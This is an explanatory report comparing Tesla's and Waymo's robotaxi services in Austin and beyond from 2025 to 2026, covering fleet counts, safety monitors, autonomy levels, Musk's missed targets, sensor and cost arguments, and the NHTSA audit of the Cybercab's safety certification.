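# Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Austin compared with Waymo's

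## What was reported about the two fleets, and the background

Tesla, the electric carmaker that Elon Musk runs, and Waymo, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, both sell rides in self-driving cars in Austin, Texas. Customers order these cars, known as robotaxis, through a phone app. Waymo began selling rides in Austin in March 2025, and Tesla followed in June with a service that it named Robotaxi.

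In December 2025, Tesla had about 30 robotaxis in Austin and Waymo had about 200, according to *Tesla Robotaxis lagging on US roads* (Ewing, 2025). Each Tesla carrying paying passengers also had a person aboard to monitor the car, while Waymo's cars carried passengers without a monitor. Tesla's shares reached a record that month, partly because, according to Ewing, many investors expected the company to dominate a market for driverless taxis worth trillions of dollars. The New York Times published the article on 25 December 2025 and the Bangkok Post reprinted it under that title two days later, so the figures describe Austin at the end of 2025.

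Waymo had started much earlier, as a self-driving car project that Google set up in 2009. It opened its first commercial taxi service in Phoenix in 2018, and by December 2025 it had more than 2,500 vehicles across Austin and four other cities. Kara Kockelman, who studies transportation at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ewing, "I've never seen a Robotaxi in Austin." An editor from the car site InsideEVs, visiting around the same time, found Teslas to ride in but saw far more Waymos.

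### Where the two numbers came from

Neither figure came from a public record, because Texas did not yet publish one. The first official count appeared in May 2026, when new state rules made companies register their automated vehicles. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) reported 42 Teslas and 577 Waymos across Texas. Tesla had earlier tried to block TechCrunch's request for state transportation department records about its service, and to stop the city of Austin from answering a records request from Reuters, according to *Tesla launches robotaxi rides in Austin with big promises and unanswered questions*, a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana.

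So Ewing turned to a website. Gizmodo's *Comparisons Between Waymo and Tesla Miss How Strange the Robotaxi Race Is* traced the figure of 30 to Robotaxi Tracker, a public count. Ethan McKanna, a robotaxi enthusiast in Austin, compiles it largely from sightings of the cars. A podcast episode on Poddtoppen also describes him as a "power user" of Waymo's rides.

A tally of sightings misses any car that nobody has reported, and it may still include cars that Tesla has withdrawn. Ewing's figure of 30 also covers all the cars deployed since June 2025, so the number working on a given evening in December could well have been smaller.

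Other estimates were similar. Earlier in 2025, Molla noted in *Google's Waymo now has 2,000 autonomous cars in service* that Tesla had never confirmed how many cars it ran in Austin. Molla therefore started with a range of 10 to 20, added the 50% increase Tesla had announced, and settled on 30 "to be generous". Late in the year, InsideEVs reported about three dozen, based on an analysis that may have used the same sightings as McKanna's count. None of these estimates is an audit, but together they leave little doubt that the fleet was in the tens. Musk had said in October that it would reach 500 by the end of the year.

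The figure of about 200 cars came from Waymo, which has some reason to round it up. The figure also doesn't show how many of the cars on the road were taking passengers at any one time. It does fit the trend, since Waymo had told Molla some months before that it had more than 100 cars in Austin. Even if Waymo had only half the cars it reported, it would still have had more than three for every Tesla.

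### How each service opened

Waymo took about a year to go from driverless testing to paid rides in Austin. In March 2024, it began "rider-only" testing there, with no human driver or monitor in the car (Waymo, 2024, *Scaling Waymo One safely across four cities this year*). That October, it started giving free rides to people on a waiting list, across 37 square miles of the city (Google, 2024, *Austin, get ready for your first fully autonomous ride!*). Paid service began on 4 March 2025 through a partnership with the ride-hailing company Uber. It also covered 37 square miles, from Hyde Park through Downtown to Montopolis, and used electric Jaguar I-PACEs (Uber, 2025).

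Tesla opened its service on 22 June 2025, on a much smaller scale and to invited customers only. Musk had spoken of starting with 10 to 20 vehicles and reaching a thousand within a few months, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Launches Long-Promised Robotaxi Service for Select Riders* (2025). TechCrunch reported an initial fleet of about 10 Model Y SUVs. Rides cost a flat $4.20. The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight in an area of several square miles that excluded the airport, and Tesla warned that bad weather might interrupt the service. A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat on every ride.

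Most of what the public saw of those first days came from riders' videos, and Tesla had sent many of its invitations to its most vocal online supporters. The videos showed the cars parking on the street and stopping for pedestrians without trouble. Ed Niedermeyer, who has written a book about Tesla and had come to Austin to watch, saw a car with no customer aboard brake suddenly twice, once in the middle of an intersection. Both times it was passing police vehicles parked in nearby lots. These few anecdotes can't establish how well the software drove, and the favourable ones came from riders Tesla had chosen.

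Texas law placed few requirements on either company. In June 2025, it required driverless vehicles to have cameras and insurance and to obey traffic rules, but it did not require their operators to hold a rideshare licence. This helps explain why both companies could charge for rides in Austin despite being at such different stages.

### Taking a ride

Each company accepts trips only within a mapped service area. A larger area makes the service more useful but spreads the same number of cars over more streets, so comparing the fleets requires both the number of cars and the size of the area.

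Customers in Austin requested an ordinary Uber ride, such as an UberX, because they could not order a Waymo directly. If a Waymo was nearby, the app might offer it at no extra cost, and the customer could accept or switch to a car with a human driver. On its page for Uber riders, Waymo promised only a chance of a match, though a setting in the app improved the odds. A display on the car's roof showed the customer's initials, and the customer unlocked the car with their phone. Up to four people could ride, in any seat but the driver's. Riders could reach a support agent through the app or the screen in the car.

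Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi* tells customers to enter a destination inside the zone on the map in Tesla's own app, which estimates the fare before they confirm. During the trip they can follow the car's progress on a touchscreen, call support, or ask the car to pull over or stop. The ride was fairly similar to Waymo's for passengers in the back seat, but the large difference in 2025 was that Tesla had an employee in the front.

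### Safety monitors, driverless rides and Level 4

Tesla calls that employee a safety monitor. The monitors' duties were unclear at the launch. TechCrunch's reporters thought that monitors were probably not meant to correct the software before it made a mistake, though they might have a switch to stop the car. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, reported that the monitors had buttons to stop the car or make it pull over.

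Within about a month, a monitor had to use that power. On the day Tesla first enlarged the service area, Joe Tegtmeyer, a Tesla enthusiast, was riding in a car that tried to cross a railway line as a locomotive approached. "The robotaxi did not see that," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). The monitor stopped the car until the train had passed. Tegtmeyer remained enthusiastic about the service and wanted Tesla to add more cars.

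A safety monitor in the passenger seat can stop a car but can't easily steer it. Electrek (2025) argued that Tesla had chosen the seat for appearances and made the cars less safe, because someone behind the wheel has more ways to correct an error. Its point about the controls is hard to dispute. Electrek was guessing about Tesla's motive, although Tesla did later move the monitor to the driver's seat as the service expanded onto highways (Electrek, *Tesla moves 'Robotaxi' safety monitor from passenger to driver's seat*).

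A driverless ride, which Tesla calls "unsupervised", has no company employee in the car. Engineers use a more exact scale, maintained by the standards body SAE International, that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, and the human must respond when it asks for help. At Level 4 the car does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped area or fair weather, and if it meets something it can't handle, it must bring itself to a safe state without waiting for a human. Level 5 would be the same with no limits on place or conditions.

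Waymo's cars operate at Level 4, as The Daily Texan (2025), the University of Texas student newspaper, noted before Tesla's launch. The level of Tesla's cars was less clear. The Full Self-Driving software that Tesla sells to car owners is Level 2 despite its name, because a human must supervise it continually. Musk described the version in the Austin cars as new and "unsupervised", while Electrek called it an update of the supervised consumer product. Tesla's listing in Apple's app store described the Austin rides as "autonomous" and those in California's Bay Area, where an employee sat in the driver's seat, as "non-autonomous". A monitor's presence does not by itself mean that a car is below Level 4, because companies also put people in Level 4 cars while testing them. But a company that keeps a monitor on every paid ride has not yet shown that its cars can operate without one.

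A monitored car and a driverless car are different products, even if they look the same and run the same route. If a monitored car completes a thousand trips without a crash, the software may have driven well, or the monitor may have stepped in whenever it was about to fail. An outsider can't tell which without a record of the interventions. A company that sends out a car without a monitor is relying on the software to cope alone. Each extra monitored car on the road also needs another employee inside it.

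Waymo and its former rival Cruise had also used human safety operators, but TechCrunch pointed out that companies traditionally did this while testing, not while selling rides. In December 2025, Tesla was charging customers for something close to what Waymo had treated as a test. None of Tesla's 30 cars in Austin took paying passengers without an employee aboard, while about 200 of Waymo's did. Tesla was trying to change that, and Ewing noted that someone had spotted one of its cars driving through the city that month with nobody inside.

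Waymo's driverless cars still need some human help. When their software is uncertain what to do, they can request advice from staff elsewhere, which is known as remote assistance. This system can be overwhelmed. The weekend before Ewing's article appeared, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights, and Waymo's cars faltered at them. Their requests for human feedback created a backlog, and Waymo shut down its service there. Gizmodo suggested that safety drivers in the cars might have eased the problem. That seems plausible for a blackout, though it would mean paying for one person per car all year round.

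Tesla later narrowed the gap in Austin, and in one week of October 2026 its cars there covered more miles than Waymo's. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) added that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally. Some observers take the difference between the fleets as evidence that Tesla is far behind, while others expect Tesla to add cars faster than Waymo can. The investor Gary Black has focused on the cost of the safety monitors.

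## The view that Tesla is far behind

Sceptics think Tesla is far behind because it appeared to have everything a robotaxi company needs in Austin except software that can drive. It had a car factory in the city, and Texas had few requirements for driverless vehicles in 2025. Customers wanted more rides than the service could supply, and waits often passed 40 minutes, according to ArenaEV. In the spring before the launch, *Tesla robotaxi elon musk earnings promise fantasy*, on the site techyes, pointed out that nothing stopped Tesla from deploying dozens or even hundreds of driverless cars. Musk said in May 2025 that 10,000 were possible in theory on the first day, according to Hetzner (2025) in *‘Elon is gambling’*.

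Six months after opening its Austin service, Tesla had only about 30 cars there, all of them monitored. A company limited only by its supply of cars would have put many more on the road by then, so sceptics conclude that the software was not ready to drive alone.

Elias Martinez, an early tester of Full Self-Driving, told Hetzner that the software has to be nearly flawless before a fleet can grow, because each added car raises the odds that one will crash. Martinez hosts the FSD Community Tracker, where Tesla owners log problems. In July 2025 its data showed a critical disengagement, in which the driver takes over to avoid danger, about every 340 miles. If each robotaxi drove 100 miles a day at that rate, ten cars would have about three such situations daily and 500 cars would have about 150. Monitors could catch most of them, but cars without monitors would have to handle them on their own.

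Those owners were using the version Tesla sold to the public. Martinez inferred from similar mistakes, such as driving in the wrong lane, that the newer Austin version was about as good. That is a reasonable guess, but only Tesla could check it against the record of interventions in Austin.

### Who has said so, and when

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University and the most guarded of the critics, wrote shortly before the June 2025 launch that nobody outside Tesla could know whether the cars would be safe, and that running 10 or 20 of them would not settle the question. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death. Ten cars each covering 50,000 miles a year would take 200 years to drive that far, so a small pilot can look safe even if its software is poor. Koopman expected problems to appear as the fleet grew.

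Quartz's *Tesla is racing to a robotaxi future. Waymo is already there* quotes Koopman, who told Reuters within days of Tesla's Austin launch that it was "awfully early" for so many videos of erratic driving. The service had logged 14 crashes by the end of January 2026. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reports an estimate that this was nearly four times the human crash rate.

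Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, thought the launch revealed little about Tesla's larger plans. In iTiger's *Tesla Robotaxi Launch*, a June 2025 analysis, he compared the launch to announcing a trip to Mars and then going to Cleveland. The next month he told Musk Watch that a single ride can show that a system is unsafe but can't show that it is safe.

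In December 2025 Jeff Dean, the chief scientist at Google DeepMind, called Waymo's system the most advanced large-scale use of "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a physical machine. When someone on X asked how it compared with Tesla's, Dean replied that Tesla had nowhere near Waymo's 96 million rider-only miles, according to CleanTechnica's *The Tesla vs. Waymo Battle Rages on with New Comments* (2025). Musk answered, "Waymo never really had a chance against Tesla." Dean is not neutral, since his employer shares a parent company with Waymo, but the gap in rider-only miles was beyond dispute.

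The same month, Matthew Wansley, a professor at the Cardozo School of Law who has worked in the industry, was "deeply skeptical" that Tesla was close to a real automated driving system, as Futurism's *Cash Cab Grab* reported.

Financial and industry analysts also took this view as the delay lengthened. In June 2026 Tesla had 59 robotaxis in three Texas cities, which Garrett Nelson of the research firm CFRA called "well short of even our very bearish outlook" in Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). In the same article, Smith said Tesla was "clearly not confident in the reliability of their technologies".

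Paul Miller, an analyst at Forrester, also used Dean's measure in July. By then Tesla had reported 380,000 miles without a monitor aboard, while Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. Waymo's total was nearly 600 times as large. The difference in fleet size was smaller. In early September, Tesla had more than 200 driverless robotaxis in six cities and Waymo had more than 4,000 in 14, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

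### Waymo's "false summit" argument

Counting cars and miles shows that Tesla was behind, but not whether it was on a route that could catch up. Waymo addressed that question on 26 August 2026 in a blog post by Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software. Improving a driver-assistance system in the hope of reaching full autonomy is a "false summit", according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A false summit is a lower peak that climbers mistake for the top of the mountain. The post presents ten separate lessons, but several of them combine into one argument:

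1. The hardest situations in driving are rare, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway. No company can wait to meet them all on the road, so it must also create them in simulation. The simulated traffic has to react to the car, because vehicles in a replayed recording carry on regardless of what it does.
2. Supervised driving hides some of these situations. A human may smooth over an odd moment without noticing, and the company never learns what the software would have done.
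3. Once the human leaves, something else has to catch mistakes. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so that one sensor can cover for another. A separate program also checks every path that the driving software proposes and can block a dangerous one. A pure "end-to-end" system, a neural network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, lacks that independent check, and engineers find it hard to see how it reaches its decisions.
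4. The company then needs a way to decide when the car is ready, using several kinds of test as well as expert judgement. Good performance with a human watching is not enough.
5. Driverless miles expose problems that all of this missed. The company uses them to retrain the software, tests the result and sends it back onto the road. A company that keeps a human in the car gets much less from this cycle.

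A driver-assistance system could improve for years under human supervision, then stall if its maker finds that removing the human takes different sensors, extra safeguards and new evidence.

Waymo's post did not name Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, connected it to the company because Tesla relies on cameras alone and trains its software on data from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible. Axios also read the post as a jab at Tesla in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

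Some steps in this argument are stronger than others. Supervised miles hide some failures, but Tesla can learn that something went wrong whenever a driver takes over. It misses the cases where the driver compensated without taking over, and nobody outside the company knows how common those are.

Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. This deserves some weight because Waymo has more relevant experience than anyone else. But it is a competitor's account of its own trials, and Axios noted that Waymo's head start would give it an advantage under the standards it wants the industry to adopt.

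The last step of Waymo's argument supports only the conclusion that Tesla had to start collecting driverless experience, which it did in January 2026. Every company, including Waymo, starts with no driverless miles, so the need for that experience doesn't show that a company that began with driver assistance can never achieve driverless operation.

### Musk's targets and what happened

Sceptics can also cite Tesla's own forecasts, which show that the company expected to move much faster than it has. Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla would run without monitors by the end of the year. In *Tesla Earnings Call Offers Self Driving Updates, Similar Predictions* (2025), Brad Templeton, who covers self-driving cars for Forbes, called that the company's boldest prediction because it left little more than two months. The table compares this and other targets with the outcomes. All the statements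 are Musk's except the last, which comes from a Tesla presentation to investors.

| Date of statement | Target | Outcome | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "a million robotaxis on the road" by 2020 | No service until June 2025, then perhaps a dozen cars | Quartz |
| April 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026 | More than 200 driverless robotaxis in early September 2026 | iTiger, The Texas Tribune |
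| July 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for "about half the population of the US" by the end of 2025 | Monitored rides in Austin; human drivers in the Bay Area | Insurance Journal |
| October 2025 | "500 or more" cars in the Austin area by the end of 2025 | About 30 | Insurance Journal, Ewing |
| October 2025 | No monitors by the end of 2025 | First driverless rides on 22 January 2026, in one car | Templeton, InsideEVs |
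| November 2025 | Austin fleet to "roughly double next month", to about 60 | About 30 | Electrek, Ewing |
| January 2026 | Seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026 | No more than three by then; two more in July | CTV News |

Gizmodo's *Waymo Is Fleetmogging Tesla in Texas* reported that Musk had cut the target from 500 to 60, but Musk gave no number in his post on X. He promised to double the fleet, and 60 is twice the roughly 30 cars that outsiders had counted. Tesla's fleet in all of Texas was still only 59 the following June.

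A missed target is weaker evidence about the software than it seems, because Musk's forecasts have been far too high since at least 2019 and another miss was likely however good the technology was in 2025. The November promise is harder to dismiss as long-range optimism, since it was for about 30 extra cars the following month.

The small size of Tesla's fleet in December is only indirect evidence about its software, so the sceptics' reasoning is incomplete. Tesla could have doubled a monitored fleet without improving the software, by putting an employee in each new car. ArenaEV suggested that staffing was the obstacle, since 500 cars working several shifts would need more than a thousand monitors. Tesla may have been unable to hire that many people, or unwilling to pay them. Its continued use of monitors is more direct evidence about the software.

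### Unready software or caution?

Tesla's lack of driverless cars may mean that it knew its software made too many mistakes, or that it had good software but wanted more proof before relying on it. Despite the criticism, Nelson thought that Tesla was being cautious and had reason to be. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, struck and injured a pedestrian in California. Cruise lost its permit, and the business eventually closed.

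Tesla gave a similar explanation on its earnings call in July 2026. Its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said the company wanted to sort out problems "in a smaller fleet in a controlled manner" before deploying many more cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, added that even a few vehicles can cover a lot of miles.

Showing that a self-driving car is safe does take a lot of driving. Templeton (2026), quoted in *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*, explained that people watch a car make 200 perfect trips and think it is almost ready, when it is only 1% of the way there. He put the human rate at about one minor crash every 150,000 miles. A statistical rule of thumb is that a company needs about three times that distance, or 450,000 miles, without a crash to be 95% confident that its cars do at least as well. Thirty cars each driving 100 miles a day would take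 five months to cover that distance. So Tesla could have had software as good as a human driver in late 2025 and still had a sound reason to keep its monitors. But this doesn't explain why it ran so few monitored cars, because a larger fleet would have gathered the evidence sooner.

Musk's own account supports the sceptics more than it supports the view that Tesla is simply being cautious. In April 2026 he blamed "convenience issues", saying the cars became "paranoid" and got stuck, hesitated at railway crossings, or went round in circles when construction blocked a road. Musk attributed this to programming for maximum safety, while Smith took it as a sign that the technology was not ready. According to Electrek, Musk also told investors that safety validation was limiting the expansion and that Tesla was waiting for FSD v15, a rewritten version of its software. Tesla seems to have been cautious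 in the first half of 2026 because its software was not ready.

Records of interventions would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. If monitors and remote staff almost never had to act over several hundred thousand miles, Tesla was being careful with capable software. If they had to act every few hundred miles, the software needed that supervision. Koopman argued that a car is still supervised if it relies on remote staff to notice its mistakes, though it may be autonomous if it asks for help when it needs it.

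Tesla also expanded its service area before it had many driverless cars, which is some evidence that it is behind. By March 2026 its overall Austin service area covered roughly 245 square miles, but only four to eight cars were running without monitors, according to Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* (2026). Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reported that at least four of the eight known driverless cars had not been seen for 30 days. If Tesla withdrew them, that would suggest it had found a problem, but riders may simply have missed them.

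Growth since September 2026 weakens the sceptics' case, mainly its predictions. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla had passed a million driverless miles in total by 3 September. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Texas register listed 1,107 Cybercabs by 29 November, of which riders had seen 518. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over the driving. The claim that Tesla cannot run a robotaxi without a person aboard is wrong.

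The judgement about December 2025 holds up better. Tesla's Austin fleet as a whole appeared to be running without monitors only in August 2026, when *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported the change. Either better software or more testing could explain the difference after eight months. Tesla has now passed the point where it would have stalled according to the strongest version of the "false summit" argument. However, Waymo claimed that such a system could not mature *safely*, and we can test that by seeing whether Tesla's crash rate without monitors stays low as the fleet grows.

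## The view that Tesla can grow faster than Waymo

Tesla's supporters accept that its Austin fleet was tiny in December 2025, but they think this is a poor guide to which company will end up with the larger fleet. A big robotaxi service needs many cars and software that can drive them without a human. Waymo had the software but bought its cars from other manufacturers, while Tesla had the factories but was still working on the software. Copying software to another car costs almost nothing, so on this view Tesla's fleet would stay small until the software worked, and then grow about as fast as Tesla could build cars.

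Tesla can build cars very fast. JPMorgan expected it to deliver about 1.8 million vehicles in 2026 from factories with capacity for roughly three million, according to 许's article *关于Robotaxi规模化部署和Optimus机器人上市节奏，这是摩根大通特斯拉工厂的最新调研* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Those deliveries would average nearly 5,000 vehicles a day, about the size of Waymo's entire fleet in early September 2026.

Musk has made the claim most bluntly, telling Jeff Dean in December 2025 that Waymo had never had a chance and that this would be "obvious in hindsight". According to Teslarati's *Tesla stock trading at a ‘fraction’ of its market potential*, Tesla's advantage was that it could turn cars it had already sold into robotaxis with a software update, while Waymo would probably have only the vehicles it commissioned for the purpose. Lambert reported that by October 2026, after one good week in Austin, Musk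 was calling the race no contest.

Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities, is often bullish on technology companies. Two days before Tesla launched its robotaxis in June 2025, he called self-driving one of the most important chapters in the company's history, and he thought it could almost double Tesla's market value by the end of 2026, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla may also improve faster because it makes almost everything itself. In *Cybercab Scale-up*, a post on a robotics blog, Paxton (2026) argued that Tesla can revise its software, vehicle design and production more quickly than Waymo. He left open whether Tesla would "run out of steam" first.

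### JPMorgan and the deliberately small fleet

For more than a decade JPMorgan was Wall Street's most stubborn Tesla sceptic. Its analyst Ryan Brinkman focused on the car business and near-term deliveries, according to Sherwood News' *Longtime Tesla bear JPMorgan upgraded Tesla and raised its price target*. Rajat Gupta took over in May 2026, and on 5 June he upgraded the shares from "underweight" to "neutral", which is not a recommendation to buy. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that his main reason was that Tesla's value increasingly came from self-driving and robotics more than from near-term earnings. The Miami Herald quoted him as writing that Tesla had a "unique advantage" that was "unmatched at an industrial level scale". The upgrade seems to reflect a new analyst with a longer horizon more than events in Texas, where the fleet was still small.

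In August, after visiting Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, and meeting its investor relations staff, JPMorgan's analysts wrote that the fleet was small because Tesla was deliberately limiting the number of Model Ys it added. Tesla "expressed confidence in its ability to scale Cybercab in the near-term", according to Benzinga's *JPMorgan Says Tesla Is Confident of Scaling Cybercab Operations* (2026). On that view, adding more Model Ys would have meant spending money on a fleet that Tesla was about to replace. The analysts expected growth to speed up between late 2026 and early 2027.

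But JPMorgan also named the release of FSD v15 as the trigger for that growth. Tesla told the bank that v15 combined seven core technologies and that it was already testing about 40% of them in its robotaxis. If Tesla needed new software to expand the fleet, a preference for the Cybercab can't be the whole reason the fleet was small. Musk had told investors in July that safety was the "constraint", a remark quoted in *More On Robotaxis* (2026), a blog post very critical of Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla says FSD v15 is a ‘step-change,’ Optimus sells in 2027* objected that JPMorgan had mostly relayed Tesla's account with little pushback, and noted that Musk had already called version 14.3 the "last piece of the puzzle" in April.

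Deliberate restraint doesn't explain the small size of Tesla's fleet in December 2025 either. Musk had promised 500 cars that autumn and then a doubled fleet, all before the first Cybercab had left the factory, and Tesla missed the expansion he announced.

The explanation is more believable for the summer of 2026, because Tesla launched the Cybercab two weeks after JPMorgan's note and quickly added more of them. Riders had seen 518 in Texas by 29 November, or about 180 for each month of service. Waymo's national fleet grew at a similar rate between December 2025 and September 2026, so by that measure Tesla had matched Waymo's pace but not passed it. More Cybercabs were registered in Texas than riders had seen, which suggests that Tesla could soon grow faster.

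### Cameras, lidar and maps

Optimists expect Tesla to need less equipment in each car and less preparation in each city. The Cybercab has eight exterior cameras and no lidar, and its software was trained on large amounts of recorded driving. Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras. They also have a detailed map of each city, with features such as lanes, kerbs and traffic signals, so the software has the approximate layout of a street before the car reaches it.

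Software that doesn't depend on such a map should transfer to new streets more easily. As evidence, Paxton noted that Tesla already offers its driver-assistance system in many countries, and that Wayve, a British company with a similar approach, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. These examples show that learned driving can cope with unfamiliar places, but not that the software makes few enough mistakes to drive without a human. Paxton accepted that reliability was the main question.

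Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, answered the argument for cameras in a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, which *More On Robotaxis* quotes. He granted that humans drive with their eyes alone, and that cameras are a reasonable choice for a company that wants to match human performance or build a driver-assistance product. But he said that for a company that wants to be much safer than humans, weak sensing "leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

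His reason is that each sensor measures something different. Cameras capture colour and fine detail but do badly in darkness and glare. Lidar measures the scene's three-dimensional shape and works in the dark. Radar penetrates fog and rain and measures speed directly. Waymo's software merges all three into one picture. Dolgov gave an example from a dust storm in Phoenix, where the camera showed almost nothing while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside.

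Waymo chose those examples, and they don't show how often such conditions arise. A camera-only car could also slow down or stop when it can't see, and Tesla warned its first riders that bad weather might interrupt the service. So the lack of lidar might limit when and where Tesla can operate before it reduces safety. Such limits would still be a disadvantage for a company trying to replace ordinary taxis.

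The claim about maps is easier to check, because both companies opened new cities in 2026. Tesla surveyed Austin before its launch there, although in principle it needs only cars, a depot and permission. It seems to prepare elsewhere too: Paxton noted that 17 of its robotaxis had been seen in Bellevue, Washington, where it was not yet offering rides. Even with its mapping, Waymo went from five cities in December 2025 to 14 in early September 2026, while Tesla added five to Austin: Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Waymo's larger expansion suggests that detailed maps are not the main obstacle to opening new cities.

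### How much the cheaper car matters

Paxton thinks Waymo's vehicle is "almost certainly" much more expensive than the Cybercab, for which Musk promised a price below $30,000. The gap is probably narrowing. According to *More On Robotaxis*, lidar might have been too expensive five years ago, but most Chinese electric cars now include it as standard. Waymo's new Ojai van also has about 42% fewer sensors than its Jaguars, with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars instead of 29, five and six.

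As an illustration, if a Waymo still cost $50,000 more than a Cybercab and each car lasted 300,000 miles, the difference would be about 17 cents a mile.

How much 17 cents matters depends on the fare, and ride-hailing companies charge about $2.50 to $3 a mile. Tesla told JPMorgan that a Model Y or Model 3 costs 50 to 60 cents a mile over its life if it works as a robotaxi, covering four to five times the distance of a private car. The cost per paid mile is higher because robotaxis also drive without passengers. *More On Robotaxis* discusses a report by Hunter College researchers, who found that Waymo's cars in California drove 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger. At that ratio, Tesla's figure becomes roughly 86 cents to $1.03 per paid mile, still far below the fare.

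With margins like that, Waymo could match Tesla's fares, and its more expensive cars would have little effect on its profits. But Tesla's long-run target is about 30 cents a mile, using vehicles designed as robotaxis, and it hopes to attract people who would otherwise drive themselves. Ride-hailing accounts for only a few per cent of all travel. If Tesla reached that target and cut its fares towards cost, an extra 17 cents a mile would be more than half of Tesla's total cost, and Waymo would struggle to compete. The optimists' argument about cheap cars is therefore much stronger for a mass market in the 2030s than for Austin in 2026, and it depends on a target that Tesla set itself and has not met.

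### The Cybercab

The Cybercab is Tesla's attempt to build that cheaper vehicle. It seats two people, so a group of three still needs a Model Y, and its boot holds about two suitcases and two carry-on bags. The car's federal environmental certificate, issued in May 2026, lists front-wheel drive, a single 219-horsepower motor and a calculated range of 418 miles. A buyer would see a different range on the window sticker, according to EVXL's *Tesla Cybercab Clears EPA Certification With 219 HP, Front-Wheel Drive* (2026).

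Tesla builds the Cybercab in Austin using what it calls an "unboxed" process. It assembles large sections of the car in parallel and joins them at the end, whereas a conventional factory moves a car body along a line while workers add parts to it. Tesla's method should make assembly quicker, which matters because the argument that Tesla can grow faster than Waymo depends on building many cars.

Tesla usually misses its deadlines, but it met the one for the Cybercab. Musk said in October 2024 that production would probably begin before 2027, and the first car came off the line in February 2026 (Jewiss, 2026, *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*). By 1 July Tesla was testing Cybercabs on Austin's roads (Curry, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*). On 3 September it added dozens of them to its Austin service, the start of what Musk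 says will be a national rollout (Fortune, 2026). Nobody can yet check the promised price, because at the launch Tesla offered fleet buyers only a form to register interest.

If Tesla finds a serious fault in a Model Y's software, it can put an employee behind the wheel and keep the car in service. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so a fleet made up mostly of Cybercabs would have to stop until Tesla fixed the fault.

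### The federal review of its safety certification

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and they can sell a new model without a federal agency first approving its safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can check afterwards. Many of the standards assume a human driver. One requires a foot control for the brakes, and the Cybercab has no pedals.

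On the day of the Austin launch, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind Tesla's certification, including how much it relied on Tesla deciding that certain standards did not apply to the car. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had taken the slower route of petitioning NHTSA for its own vehicle, and won approval in July 2026 (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, 2026).

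A week after the launch, on 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) put the amount at stake at $139 million. Besides the brakes, the agency asked about mirrors and about turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. It also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them later might break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

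Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA moved the deadline from 30 September to 30 October. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, published on 6 November, that Tesla has now replied, but the public version of its answer is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Outsiders therefore don't know how Tesla argues that a car without pedals complies with a rule about a foot control.

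The audit does not establish that Tesla broke the rules, and the rules are changing. Pulse 2.0's *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Tesla Cybercab Self-Certification Following Austin Deployment* explains that NHTSA has begun work on eight revisions, including changes to the rules on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors, but manufacturers must meet the present standards until it finishes. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes the dispute as mainly about timing, since the Trump administration also wants to remove barriers to self-driving cars. A permanent ban on the design is therefore unlikely, but an adverse finding could delay the Cybercab for months, and Tesla's expansion depends on that one model.

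A petitioner also alleged to NHTSA in September that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied three links to video footage. The agency opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries.

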